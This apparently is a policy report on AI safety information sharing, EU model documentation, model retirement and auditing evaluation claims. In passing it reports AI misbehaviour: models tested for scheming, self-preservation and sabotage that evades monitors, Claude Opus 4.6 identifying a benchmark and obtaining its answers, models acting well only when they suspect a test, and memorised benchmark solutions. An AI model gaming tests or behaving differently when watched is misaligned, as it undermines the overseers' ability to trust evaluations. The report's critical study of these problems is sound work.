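In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Both companies relaxed some filters outside the models that would have interfered with the tests, and they published the results on 27 August.

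| | Anthropic testing OpenAI | OpenAI testing Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Subjects | Help with misuse, sycophancy, whistleblowing, self-preservation, hidden sabotage | Conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, invented facts, scheming |
| Scale of a main test | About 1,000 simulated conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns | 13 scheming scenarios, each run 100 times |
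| Good result | o3 mostly matched or beat Anthropic's own models | Both models got perfect scores on protecting a secret password |
| Bad result | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests | The models refused up to 70% of questions in tests for invented facts |

*Sycophancy* is excessive agreement with the user, which can include encouraging delusions. Bowman and colleagues found that every model they tested, including Anthropic's own, was sycophantic to some degree, except o3. The Forum's agreement covers only large risks to national security and public safety, so it probably wouldn't cover this finding.

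The refusals were partly a strength because they helped Anthropic's models avoid many false answers. o3 gave more correct answers but also invented more. OpenAI had also switched off web browsing, which users would normally have.

A customer cannot use these results to judge which company's models are safer, and both companies warned readers against precise comparisons. Anthropic ran OpenAI's models in software built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of transcripts. Anthropic could not test o3-pro because its software did not support that model. OpenAI's automatic grader made more mistakes on Claude's answers than on answers from OpenAI's models. After reviewing many errors by hand, OpenAI concluded that these mistakes explained most of the apparent gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models on one jailbreak test.

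The exercise was more useful to the developers. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's findings generally matched problems it was already working on. But Anthropic also tested for behaviour that OpenAI had not prioritised, such as whistleblowing. Anthropic learned about limitations in its own models and tests.

Both companies tested models that were already on sale, so neither could influence the other's decision to release them. A company that relies on a rival for access could also lose it over a commercial dispute unrelated to testing. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools that same August, alleging that OpenAI's programmers had broken its terms of service.

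Testing by rivals does not seem to have become routine since. Anthropic expected it to remain a small part of its work because it takes a lot of organising. In September 2026, Elon Musk proposed that competing companies test each other's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Developers would then have time to act on a warning before release, but they would also see their rivals' unreleased products. A government tester or an independent evaluator could do much of the same testing without revealing those products to competitors.

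### Information about copied models

*Distillation* means training one model on another's outputs. Companies legitimately distill their own models to make smaller versions. Meserole told Congress that when outsiders distill a model on a large scale against its developer's terms, the copy can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier then releases the model openly, anyone can use it. He noted that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has faced accusations of copying American models this way.

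Each developer sees only the requests sent to its own models, and someone trying to copy models could spread requests across several companies. Pooling information about suspicious accounts would therefore help developers detect copying. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI described the problem separately in February 2026. Meserole singled out copying as a subject on which companies needed clearer legal guidance, but did not describe any exchange between the three about it.

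The developers also have a commercial reason to stop others from copying their models, since a cheap copy takes their customers. They should share only the signs of copying and let each company decide which accounts to close, because an agreement to cut off a named competitor could look like a boycott.

### The planned standards body

In September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing a body called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* explains that the idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry body that oversees American brokers. The AI companies plan to start theirs without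 government oversight, whereas the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises the brokers' authority.

The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn has a fuller account by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. According to this account, the authority would:

- support outside testing before release;
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises;
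- accredit independent auditors.

Its organisers had not decided whether it would test models itself or how it would divide the work with the government's testing center. The White House had considered a joint public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

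Common reporting rules would make safety findings easier to compare, and accredited auditors could check claims that the Forum currently asks outsiders to take on trust. But the companies would write the standards for judging their own models. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the large American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but his question about who writes the rules is fair. Publishing draft standards and giving outsiders some votes would be a reasonable answer.

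Another new body may also add little. Meserole had advised policymakers in June to strengthen existing channels, because this would be faster than building new institutions. Someone who had worked with the Forum objected to the new authority, arguing that companies and policymakers sometimes create an organisation in response to public worry without solving the problem.

### Developers outside the group

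SpaceXAI, Cohere and every Chinese developer are outside the Forum. In February 2026, the Forum planned to try sharing information with non-members, beginning with other frontier companies, and in May it was still working on this. The new authority could include a different set of developers. Meta belongs to the Forum, but the authority's organisers did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of assessments. They could add these developers later if their models became capable enough.

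Leaving these companies out weakens everyone's protection, because an attacker who can no longer use a jailbreak on six companies' models can try it on a seventh. Developers of open models need warnings before release, because they cannot recall a flawed model once people have downloaded it.

Sharing with Chinese developers is harder. Export controls may forbid some of it, and American companies are unlikely to send their jailbreak collections to a company they suspect of copying their models. They could still describe a type of weakness without sharing the prompts that exploit it, or publish the details once their own models are fixed. Bowman and colleagues think that openly releasing test materials reaches more developers than direct cooperation. Anthropic has openly released SHADE-Arena, a set of tests for whether an agent can carry out sabotage without a monitor noticing, so Chinese developers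 can run the tests without joining a sharing agreement.

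## Informing the companies and people who build on a model

A downstream developer, such as the firm in the first section that sells hospitals a note-taking assistant, usually doesn't belong to a sharing agreement and never sees a Model Report. It has to work out whether a model suits its product, which safeguards come with the model and which it must add itself. It also has to plan for the model's developer changing the model or switching it off.

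In the EU, firms that build on a model have a legal right to some of the information they need. The current text of the AI Act's rule, given in the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires model developers to supply these firms with documentation that provides "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and lets them meet their own legal duties.

### The Model Documentation Form

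The EU Code of Practice sets out this duty in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, where each row covers one item of information and tick-boxes show who should get it. Developers must give downstream developers the items ticked for them without waiting for a request, but the authorities get theirs only when the AI Office asks for specific items and explains why it needs them.

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream developers |
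|---|---|---|---|
| Name, versions, release dates and any model it derives from | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture, in about 20 words | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Intended uses, usage policy and suitable types of product | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Instructions for integration; required hardware and software | No | No | Yes |
| Type and source of training data, and how the developer cleaned it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
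| Subjects, languages and regions in the data; checks for bias | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training method and reasons for design choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Computing used for training | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Energy used for training | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose a model has 730 billion parameters (a rough measure of its size) and its training took $2.4 \times 10^{26}$ operations. The developer gives the AI Office both figures. For national authorities, it ticks the range from 500 billion to 1 trillion parameters and gives the number of operations as $10^{26}$. Downstream developers get the same parameter range but no computing figure.

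Withholding the exact figure does downstream developers little harm. The figure would help a rival estimate what the model cost, but a hospital supplier has no use for it. Giving only a range for parameters is legally a little odd, because the European Commission's *Annex XII* includes the "number of parameters" in the minimum that downstream developers must receive, but few of them could do much with the exact number.

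The missing descriptions of training data matter more. A firm selling to Polish hospitals would like to know how much medicine and Polish the training data contained. The developer has to record the data's main subjects and languages, as well as the checks for bias, but only the authorities can ask for those rows of the Form.

The Form has no field for test results, including those of safety tests, and Annex XII doesn't list them. Article 53 requires developers to record evaluation results, but for the authorities. A downstream developer who wants them therefore has to look for a system card, which may not exist. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules generally apply to models trained with more than $10^{23}$ operations. That is a thousandth of the threshold in California's law, and many of the models above it are far from the frontier.

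The Open Data Institute (ODI), which commented on three drafts of the transparency chapter, also complains that open text boxes let developers give sparse answers. The Form is not machine-readable either, so a firm comparing five models has to read five documents. The Code also doesn't require developers to publish the information, but only encourages them to. Some companies, including Hugging Face, have published reports in the EU's format anyway.

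### Asking for more

Downstream developers can ask for information that the Form leaves out if they need it to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limitations and to comply with the AI Act. Under the European Commission's transparency chapter, signatories must publish a contact point for these requests and reply within a reasonable time, at most 14 days except in exceptional circumstances. Signatories can still protect their trade secrets.

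Safety test results should often qualify. The firm will probably do better asking a narrow question than requesting "all safety evaluations". For example, it could ask how often the current version missed a medical emergency in the developer's tests, and whether the filters were on. The developer would find it hard to argue that the answer is a trade secret.

Google's *EU AI Act Model Documentation Point Of Contact* is a web page where requesters first select a role. OpenAI's *EU AI Act* sends customers to a reporting form. xAI signed only the Code's safety chapter, so the 14-day limit does not bind it. Developers of openly licensed models are exempt from this documentation duty unless their models pose systemic risk.

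Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers who break these rules. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and will have shut it down by the 2027 deadline, so firms that built on it may never get the documentation.

Fourteen days is reasonable for a firm choosing a model but much too long for one whose product has just given a patient dangerous advice.

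### Failures, fine-tuning and filters

A builder can often do more with a description of a failure than with a score. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5's answers can be longer and more detailed than desirable in some harm-reduction conversations, which are about making a risky activity less dangerous. A company building a drug-advice service can then tell the model to keep its answers short and test whether it does. The Form doesn't cover known failures like this one.

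It also doesn't cover how the model behaves after *fine-tuning*, which is further training that a customer does on its own data. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so the developer's test results may no longer describe the customer's product. According to the Commission's FAQ, a customer takes on a model provider's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model, and even then the customer has to document only its changes. Almost no customer will reach that level. A developer could help by fine-tuning its model on some harmless data, repeating the safety tests and publishing the results from before and after.

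Filters and instructions also differ between access routes. Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, than it did without a system prompt through the *API*, the connection that customers' software uses to reach the model. Safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt caused the improvement. A builder who tries the model in the chat service and then connects through the API may therefore get weaker protection than the trial suggested.

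Developers deliberately give some customers a more permissive version. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes two levels of access for approved cybersecurity defenders, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Because customers can reach the same models by several routes, developers should publish a list of the routes, the filters that apply to each and what those filters catch.

OpenAI's page on the AI Act gives an encrypted channel for reporting security incidents and a form for copyright complaints and questions about the Act. Neither is meant for reporting an answer that gives a wrong dose. Every developer should name one place to report dangerous answers and state how soon someone will read each report.

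### When the model changes

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants. Previews may get only two weeks. It reserves the right to give less notice for safety or legal reasons. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models.

Builders may get less notice than they expect. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down three months later, on 14 January 2027. Neither model appears to be a specialised variant, and OpenAI's list gives no reason for the shorter notice. On 23 November, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.5 would shut down in exactly 60 days, a period that included Christmas.

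Sixty days is tight for a medical product. If the firm waits two weeks for answers from the developer, tests the replacement for three weeks and spends two more fixing problems, it has 11 days left for its hospital customers to approve the new version.

Developers have a reason to retire old models, since running them uses computing power that new models need, but they can make the change easier for the people who build on them. Anthropic publishes an earliest retirement date for each active model, so a builder choosing Claude Opus 5.5 knows that it should last until at least 22 September 2027. Anthropic also kept Claude Opus 3 available through the API on request after retiring it. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity to customers who need a model after its shutdown date.

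The recommended replacement may also change. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, someone quoted an earlier list that recommended GPT-5.5 as the successor to GPT-5. By December the list recommended GPT-6.1 Sol. A customer who started testing early would have tested a different model from the one OpenAI now suggests. The thread began when a builder asked whether the undated name "gpt-5-mini" would keep working after the dated version shut down. OpenAI's current list shows that both names stop working on 11 December.

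A fine-tuned model shuts down when its base model does. OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, and existing customers cannot start new jobs after 6 January 2027. A company with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 will lose that model eight days later and will not be able to use the service to train a replacement.

Builders also have to watch for smaller changes. In October, Anthropic removed *temperature*, a setting that controls how varied a model's answers are, from the newest version of its API. Software that still sends the setting to that version gets an error. Changes to the text itself are easier to miss because they don't cause an error. Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm, points out that Claude models launched since 2 August add an invisible watermark to their text, that customers cannot turn it off, and that Anthropic announced this through an update to a help page.

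Notices that a model is being retired often have to pass through several companies. Anthropic emails customers who use a model through its API, but Amazon Bedrock and Google's service for Claude models set their own retirement dates, so customers there have to check with the cloud company. Businesses that sell tools built on the model then have to warn their customers. For example, Make, which sells automation software, tells users in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* which two models will stop working and what to replace them with. A hospital that uses such a tool may be the last to hear, although it has the most checking to do.

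### A medical-advice assistant

Suppose a small European company wants to build an assistant that answers patients' questions about symptoms and medicines. It has never fine-tuned an OpenAI model. It plans to use GPT-6 Astra through the API, and looks for answers to ten questions in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the developer documentation.

| Question | What the company finds | Answered? |
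|---|---|---|
| How good are its answers about health? | Scores on HealthBench, a set of test conversations about health | Partly |
| Does it notice that a patient may be in danger? | Better results than earlier models on hard conversations about self-harm and violence | Partly |
| Is it safe for children? | Better results than GPT-5.6 Sol in six areas, with OpenAI's protections for minors switched on | Partly |
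| Does it refuse harmless questions? | Fewer refusals and fewer excessive caveats than before | Partly |
| Can an uploaded document hijack it? | It resisted 99.79% of such attacks in OpenAI's test | Yes |
| Does the card describe the version on sale? | The card is from 3 September; GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November | Partly |
| Can the company fine-tune it? | Not through the self-serve service, which has been closed to newcomers since May | Yes |
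| How much notice will it get of a shutdown? | Normally at least six months | Yes |
| Will the text carry a watermark? | Only if the company turns it on | Yes |
| Where does it report a dangerous answer? | Channels for security incidents and questions about the AI Act | Partly |

The four clear answers are about software and administration. The answers about medicine are all partial, and some would be partial in any system card, because OpenAI can't test a product that doesn't exist yet. The company building the product has to write its own test questions, have doctors mark the answers, and repeat the test with every new version.

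On 22 September, 19 days after release, OpenAI also corrected Astra's HealthBench scores because it had set up the test wrongly. It recorded the correction in the card's change log, which is good practice, but the entry doesn't give the size or direction of the error. A company that had chosen Astra on 10 September would have to reread the card to discover the mistake.

OpenAI also ran the self-harm conversations with a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. The company building on the model should ask whether its product will get that safeguard. It should also ask how to tell the model that a patient is 15, since the model's stricter rules apply only when the user is known or predicted to be under 18.

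A company may need to check even a good result. Fewer caveats are an improvement for most users, but a medical company wants to keep some, such as advice to see a doctor if a fever lasts. At the 99.79% rate, if patients uploaded 1,000 documents with hidden instructions, about two of the attacks would still work, so the company should not let the assistant change a prescription without human approval.

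The safeguards that the company must add are the most important part of its plan, but the table does not include them. A developer's filters mainly detect attempts to misuse the model, so they will probably not stop a confident wrong answer to an honest patient who asks how many tablets to take. The company could check every dose against a medicines database, direct anyone who describes chest pain to the emergency services, and have a pharmacist review a sample of conversations each week.

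It should also look beyond the general documentation, because developers sometimes sell separate products for healthcare. HIT Consultant (2026) describes a version of Claude that reads clinical notes in an environment designed to meet HIPAA, the US medical privacy law. A general model's system card may not cover the safeguards in such a product.

### What builders should tell the developer

Builders see failures that the developer cannot. Suppose a model gives a dangerous dose in one of every 10,000 medical conversations. A builder with 2,000 conversations a month has only an 18% chance of seeing this even once in a month:

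$$1 - 0.9999^{2000} \approx 0.18.$$

If 500 such builders share a model, they will have about 100 cases a month in total. Most will see none, and the rest will probably think they had bad luck. Only the developer can combine the reports. It can then turn them into tests, as OpenAI already does with difficult conversations from its own production data.

A useful fault report describes the model version, the access route, what went wrong, how often the builder could reproduce it, and what the builder has done about it. For example:

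> On 12 October, our assistant told a patient to take two tablets of a medicine when the leaflet says one. The patient asked a pharmacist and was not harmed. We use your September version through the API. We rewrote the question without personal details and asked it 50 times, and the error appeared 4 times. It did not appear when we left out the patient's second medicine. We have switched off dosage answers. Have other customers reported this?

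Rewriting the question solves most of the privacy problem. Deleting the patient's name would not be enough, because a rare disease and a small town can together identify someone. If the fault appears only with the original text, the builder can ask for the patient's consent, or show the conversation to the developer's engineer without handing over a copy.

The developer also needs to know how people use the model when nothing goes wrong. The builder can report monthly totals, such as the number of conversations about medicines and the share in which the assistant advised seeing a doctor, but it should leave out very small groups. If the totals show that half the patients are asking about their children, the developer knows it needs better tests of advice about children.

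Few companies exchange this kind of information. Pratt and Tanjaya, in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a report for the non-profit Partnership on AI, found that model developers may lack data about how people use their models, while the companies that have the data may be unable to share it because of privacy rules, contracts or competition. Each side can blame the other because they have not agreed on who is responsible for what.

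Anthropic sells its own healthcare tools, so a healthcare start-up that builds on Claude may not want to tell Anthropic which features patients like best. The contract could allow the developer to use a builder's reports only for safety work and bar it from sharing them with its product teams. Such limits are hard to enforce, but fault reports reveal much less about a business than usage figures do, so a builder that refuses to share usage figures should still report faults.

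Builders also have little reason to report faults if nothing seems to happen afterwards. Pratt and Tanjaya found that developers offer email addresses, forms and community portals for feedback, but rarely publish summaries of what they receive or say how they respond. They also found few incentives to take part, apart from *bug bounties*, which are payments for finding specific flaws. A short reply that confirms the fault and says when it will be fixed would take the developer little effort. Warning other customers matters more, because they may have the same problem without knowing it.

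### What end users need

The patient using the assistant has simpler questions: whether it is a person or a machine, what it often gets wrong, when to call a doctor instead, who can read what they type, and how to report a bad answer.

A system card is a poor place to look for the answers. The card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 has 232 pages, according to the personal blog kingjinsight, and would take almost eight hours to read at two minutes a page. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra is much shorter, but its seven main points are mostly about hacking, jailbreaks and monitoring, and none of them would help a patient find out how often Astra gives wrong medical advice. The patient may not even know which model the assistant runs on.

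A watermark doesn't help the patient either, because it is invisible. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* explains that EU law divides the work: the company that supplies the model must make its output recognisable as artificial, and organisations that publish such content have separate duties to disclose it. The medical company should tell patients directly that they are talking to an AI, and can answer their other questions in the same place:

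> This assistant is an AI program. It can explain common illnesses and medicines, but it sometimes gets doses wrong, so check every dose with a pharmacist. If you have chest pain or trouble breathing, call 112 now. We keep your messages for 30 days, and our pharmacists read some of them. To report a wrong answer, press the flag below it.

OpenAI could not write this notice, because it doesn't know what the assistant does or how long the company keeps messages. But the company can write the warning about doses only if it knows that the model gets them wrong. It could learn this from its own tests, from a patient who was nearly harmed, or from a developer that has already heard about the problem from other customers.

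## Checking a report's accuracy before it is sent

An honest developer can still report wrong figures. One reason is that the people who write a report may not have run the tests. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, explains that different research teams at OpenAI calculate different scores and send them to a central team for publication. At each handover, someone can attach a correct number to the wrong model or settings.

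### The claim-by-claim check

A developer can check a draft in eight steps:

1. List every factual claim, including those in captions, footnotes and the summary.
2. Tie each claim to a test run, a model version, a configuration and a date.
3. Confirm that the tested model is the one going on sale, or state the difference.
4. Have someone who did not run the key tests repeat them.
5. Read a random sample of transcripts.
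6. Look for evidence against the report's conclusions.
7. Get approval from someone who is not responsible for the launch.
8. Log every correction, before and after the report goes out.

The six-sentence report on the invented biology filter contains about a dozen claims. Here is what a checker might find wrong with four of them:

| Claim in the draft | What the checker looks at | What the checker finds |
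|---|---|---|
| All customers receive the tested version | Version numbers in the test log and on each sales route | One cloud platform still runs the old filter |
| 25 of 500 new prompts got a useful answer | The same answers, marked again by a second expert | The second expert counts 31 |
| The writers of the new prompts had not seen the first set | Access records for the first set | One writer had opened it |
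| "Three specialists then spent 80 hours" | Timesheets | They spent 80 hours in total, but a reader could think it was 80 each |

Nobody lied in any of these cases, and an editor who only read the draft would have missed all four.

Simple errors also go uncorrected in important passages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 concludes that "Sonnet Opus 4.6" does not cross a threshold for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The context makes clear which model Anthropic meant, but the error remained after Anthropic corrected other parts of the card in March.

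For the third step, the developer can compare the secure hashes of the tested file and the released file. A *secure hash* is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file, so if the two hashes match, the files are the same model. This idea comes from the EU's Model Documentation Form in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani), which includes a row for evidence of a model's authenticity, such as a secure hash.

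Sometimes a developer has a good reason to report results from a version other than the one it releases. Anthropic tested several versions of Sonnet 4.6 during training, and for many dangerous abilities it reported the highest score. This is cautious when the claim is that a model is safe enough to release, but it would be misleading in an advertisement, because customers can't buy the better version. Forlini recalls that in 2025 Meta denied using an internal version to boost Llama 4's scores, and that its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted the company had "fudged" the results.

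The person who repeats a test should use only the description in the draft. If it is too vague for them to follow, outside readers won't be able to follow it either.

Checking each claim in a report will not reveal a subject that the report leaves out. Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, rated the risk from its models very low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised this rating to low in August, after finding that its filters had not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had generated some 133 million exchanges there over eleven months. The February report had not considered these platforms, and the setting that switched off the filters had also switched off the logging, so a check of the usual records would not have found the problem.

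A developer therefore needs a second list that covers every route anyone can use to reach the model. Someone should send a harmful test prompt through each route and see whether the filter stops it.

For the sixth step, the developer should give a person time and access to argue that the report is wrong. Before publishing the August report, Anthropic gave part of this job to its own model Claude Mythos 5, which had access to internal messages, documents and code. In a 24-minute review, the model judged the draft largely faithful but found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had redacted a whole incident it could have summarized. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair, but said it would have needed more time to address some of them fully. A developer should schedule this review early enough to change the report.

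The person who approves the report should not lose a bonus if the launch slips. The safety chapter of the EU Code (*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, 2025) describes a suitable role for an executive who monitors risk management and is not also responsible for research or product development. Signatories don't have to adopt this structure, but it helps them show that they meet the Code's requirement for clear responsibilities. The executive also needs the power to remove a claim or delay the report, because otherwise the approval is a formality.

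A report is easier to check if the testers had enough time. A developer that allows them only five days will probably find its mistakes after publication. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for designing, debugging, running and analysing most evaluations of systemic risk.

### How careful testers get wrong results

A claim can match its test log and still be false if the test was flawed. Weak elicitation is the most dangerous flaw in a safety report because it makes a model look harmless. For example, a team with only the weaker of the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses could have badly underestimated GPT-6 Astra and reported its result in good faith.

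The Code requires developers to elicit a model's capabilities as skilfully as the people who might misuse it, and to give evaluators enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that lower the scores. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers reported with this standard. The good practices it records include setting flexible token limits in hacking tests and reporting results where the model had five attempts.

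A developer can also admit that its conclusion depends on elicitation. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but added that models with highly effective scaffolding might be close. This caveat makes the conclusion more useful to a regulator, who can see what could make it wrong.

Models may also behave differently when they notice they are in a test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* describes a case in which the model worked out which benchmark it was facing and obtained the answers. Getting answers this way raises a capability score. In a safety test, a model might behave well only because it suspects someone is watching, and the developer would report a good result that doesn't predict how the model treats customers.

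Testers can search transcripts for remarks about being tested and compare the model's behaviour in transcripts with and without such remarks. But a model can suspect a test without mentioning it, and measures of this awareness can disagree. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic found Opus 4.8 talked about being tested more often than recent models did, while results from Petri, an automated testing tool, suggested the opposite. Anthropic thought the Petri result was wrong. A report should include both results and the reason for preferring one.

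### Broken tasks and memorised answers

OpenAI's audits of two programming benchmarks are among the most detailed public evidence of how misleading a respected test can be. One of them, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 problems from open-source software projects. The model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change is correct. When OpenAI created this version in 2024, it had three expert engineers review each candidate problem to remove bad ones.

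For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. A second team rechecked every fault they found. At least 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details that a correct answer doesn't need | 35.5% | The tests look for a function with a particular name, which the description never mentions |
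| Tests check for things the description doesn't ask for | 18.8% | The description covers one fault, but the tests cover three |
| Other | 5.1% | None given |

This figure is easy to misquote. It applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because a model kept failing them. It amounts to 82 problems, about 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved everything except those 82 would score about 84%, and the best reported score was 80.9%, so near the top, a higher score may be weak evidence of greater programming skill.

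The other problem was that models had been trained on the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem to find out what they had memorized. For some problems, each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement. OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI's staff considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a setting that the model recalled from the software's release notes.

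Flawed tests lower the score and memory raises it, so nobody can tell from the score alone which effect is larger.

In February 2026, OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, which seemed less affected by memorised answers, but it audited the benchmark's tasks only afterwards. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of those broken (27.4% of the public tasks), while experienced engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

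An independent audit of all the tasks, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% were unsolvable. This is lower than OpenAI's figure but doesn't necessarily conflict with it, because OpenAI also counted tasks with tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, or 587. Even by OpenAI's lower count of 200 broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones, either because their tests were lenient or by some other means. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

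A developer doesn't need to audit every benchmark this thoroughly before each release. It can have an expert attempt 20 or 30 tasks, including some that the model passed, using only the instructions the model receives. It can also give the model just a task's name and see whether the model recites the answer. If someone else later shows that an important test was flawed, a signatory of the EU Code may have to update its Model Report, because the Code lists this as a reason to update.

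### Graders, late changes and selected numbers

Automatic graders sometimes fail acceptable answers and sometimes pass harmful ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card gives a score of 0.868 for avoiding hateful content, with a footnote explaining that the result came from requests to translate hateful text. OpenAI's policies allow such translations, so the grader had marked acceptable answers as failures. OpenAI found the cause because someone investigated a score that looked bad. Developers should investigate surprisingly good scores just as carefully, because a grader that misses harmful answers makes a model look safer than it is.

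A grader may also have a conflict of interest. According to The Next Web, Mythos 5's review of the draft Risk Report began with a disclosure that a Claude model was reviewing an assessment of Claude models. A Claude model might overrate the work of other Claude models or share their blind spots. Disclosing the conflict is right, but it doesn't show how large any resulting error is. To estimate that, the developer could have people rate a random sample of the same work without seeing the model's ratings, and publish how often the two sets of ratings agreed.

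Numbers can also become outdated between the test and the report. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card warns that its scores for older models come from recent versions and may differ slightly from those in earlier cards. A reader who compares two cards could mistake the difference for an error or an improvement. A developer can prevent this by printing the version and test date beside each older score.

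Selective reporting can happen without any plan to deceive, because people tend to look harder for mistakes when a result disappoints them. If a score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, a team that runs the test three times and publishes the best result will overstate the score by about 1.7 points on average. This gives the team's model an unfair advantage over a rival model that the team tested only once.

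OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra shows how hard this is to judge from outside. Forlini compared archived copies of the announcement and found that several scores had changed:

| Measure and model | First copy | Later that day | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
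| FrontierMath, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

OpenAI explained that most scores vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, the scaffold and the run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimate. That variation could account for a fall from 4.2% to 2%, but such a fall also halves the reported rate at which the model invents facts. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, noted that the system card doesn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how much of the change could be due to chance.

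Some of the changes made competitors look better, so the evidence doesn't show that OpenAI simply picked flattering numbers. For example, two Anthropic models gained one to two points on a health test. OpenAI also raised Sol's score on a hacking test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then considered reversing the change because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. Choosing the version, the settings and the number of runs before the test would have prevented most of this confusion.

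### What a sample of transcripts can show

Reading transcripts is the best way to find broken tasks and faulty graders, but nobody can read them all. The developer has to know how much it can conclude from a random sample in which it finds no errors.

Suppose the grader is wrong in a share $p$ of all transcripts. The chance that $n$ random transcripts contain no error is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

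$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Random transcripts read, with no errors found | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The five samples per evaluation in an EU Model Report can't show that a grader is accurate. Even if the grader scored all five correctly, it could still be wrong 40% of the time. Readers can use the samples to see what the tasks looked like, judge whether the scoring rule makes sense, and notice a problem that affects most of the answers. If the grader were wrong half the time, there would be only a 3% chance that it scored all five correctly.

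If officials find an error in one of the five, they know that a problem exists but little about how common it is, because the true rate could be as low as about 1%. The AI Office would then have good reason to use its right to ask for a larger sample.

Officials can also combine samples from different evaluations. If a report covers 20 evaluations, and officials check five transcripts from each and find all 100 graded correctly, the average error rate across the evaluations is probably below 3%. But one evaluation could still have a very bad grader, because officials checked only five of its transcripts.

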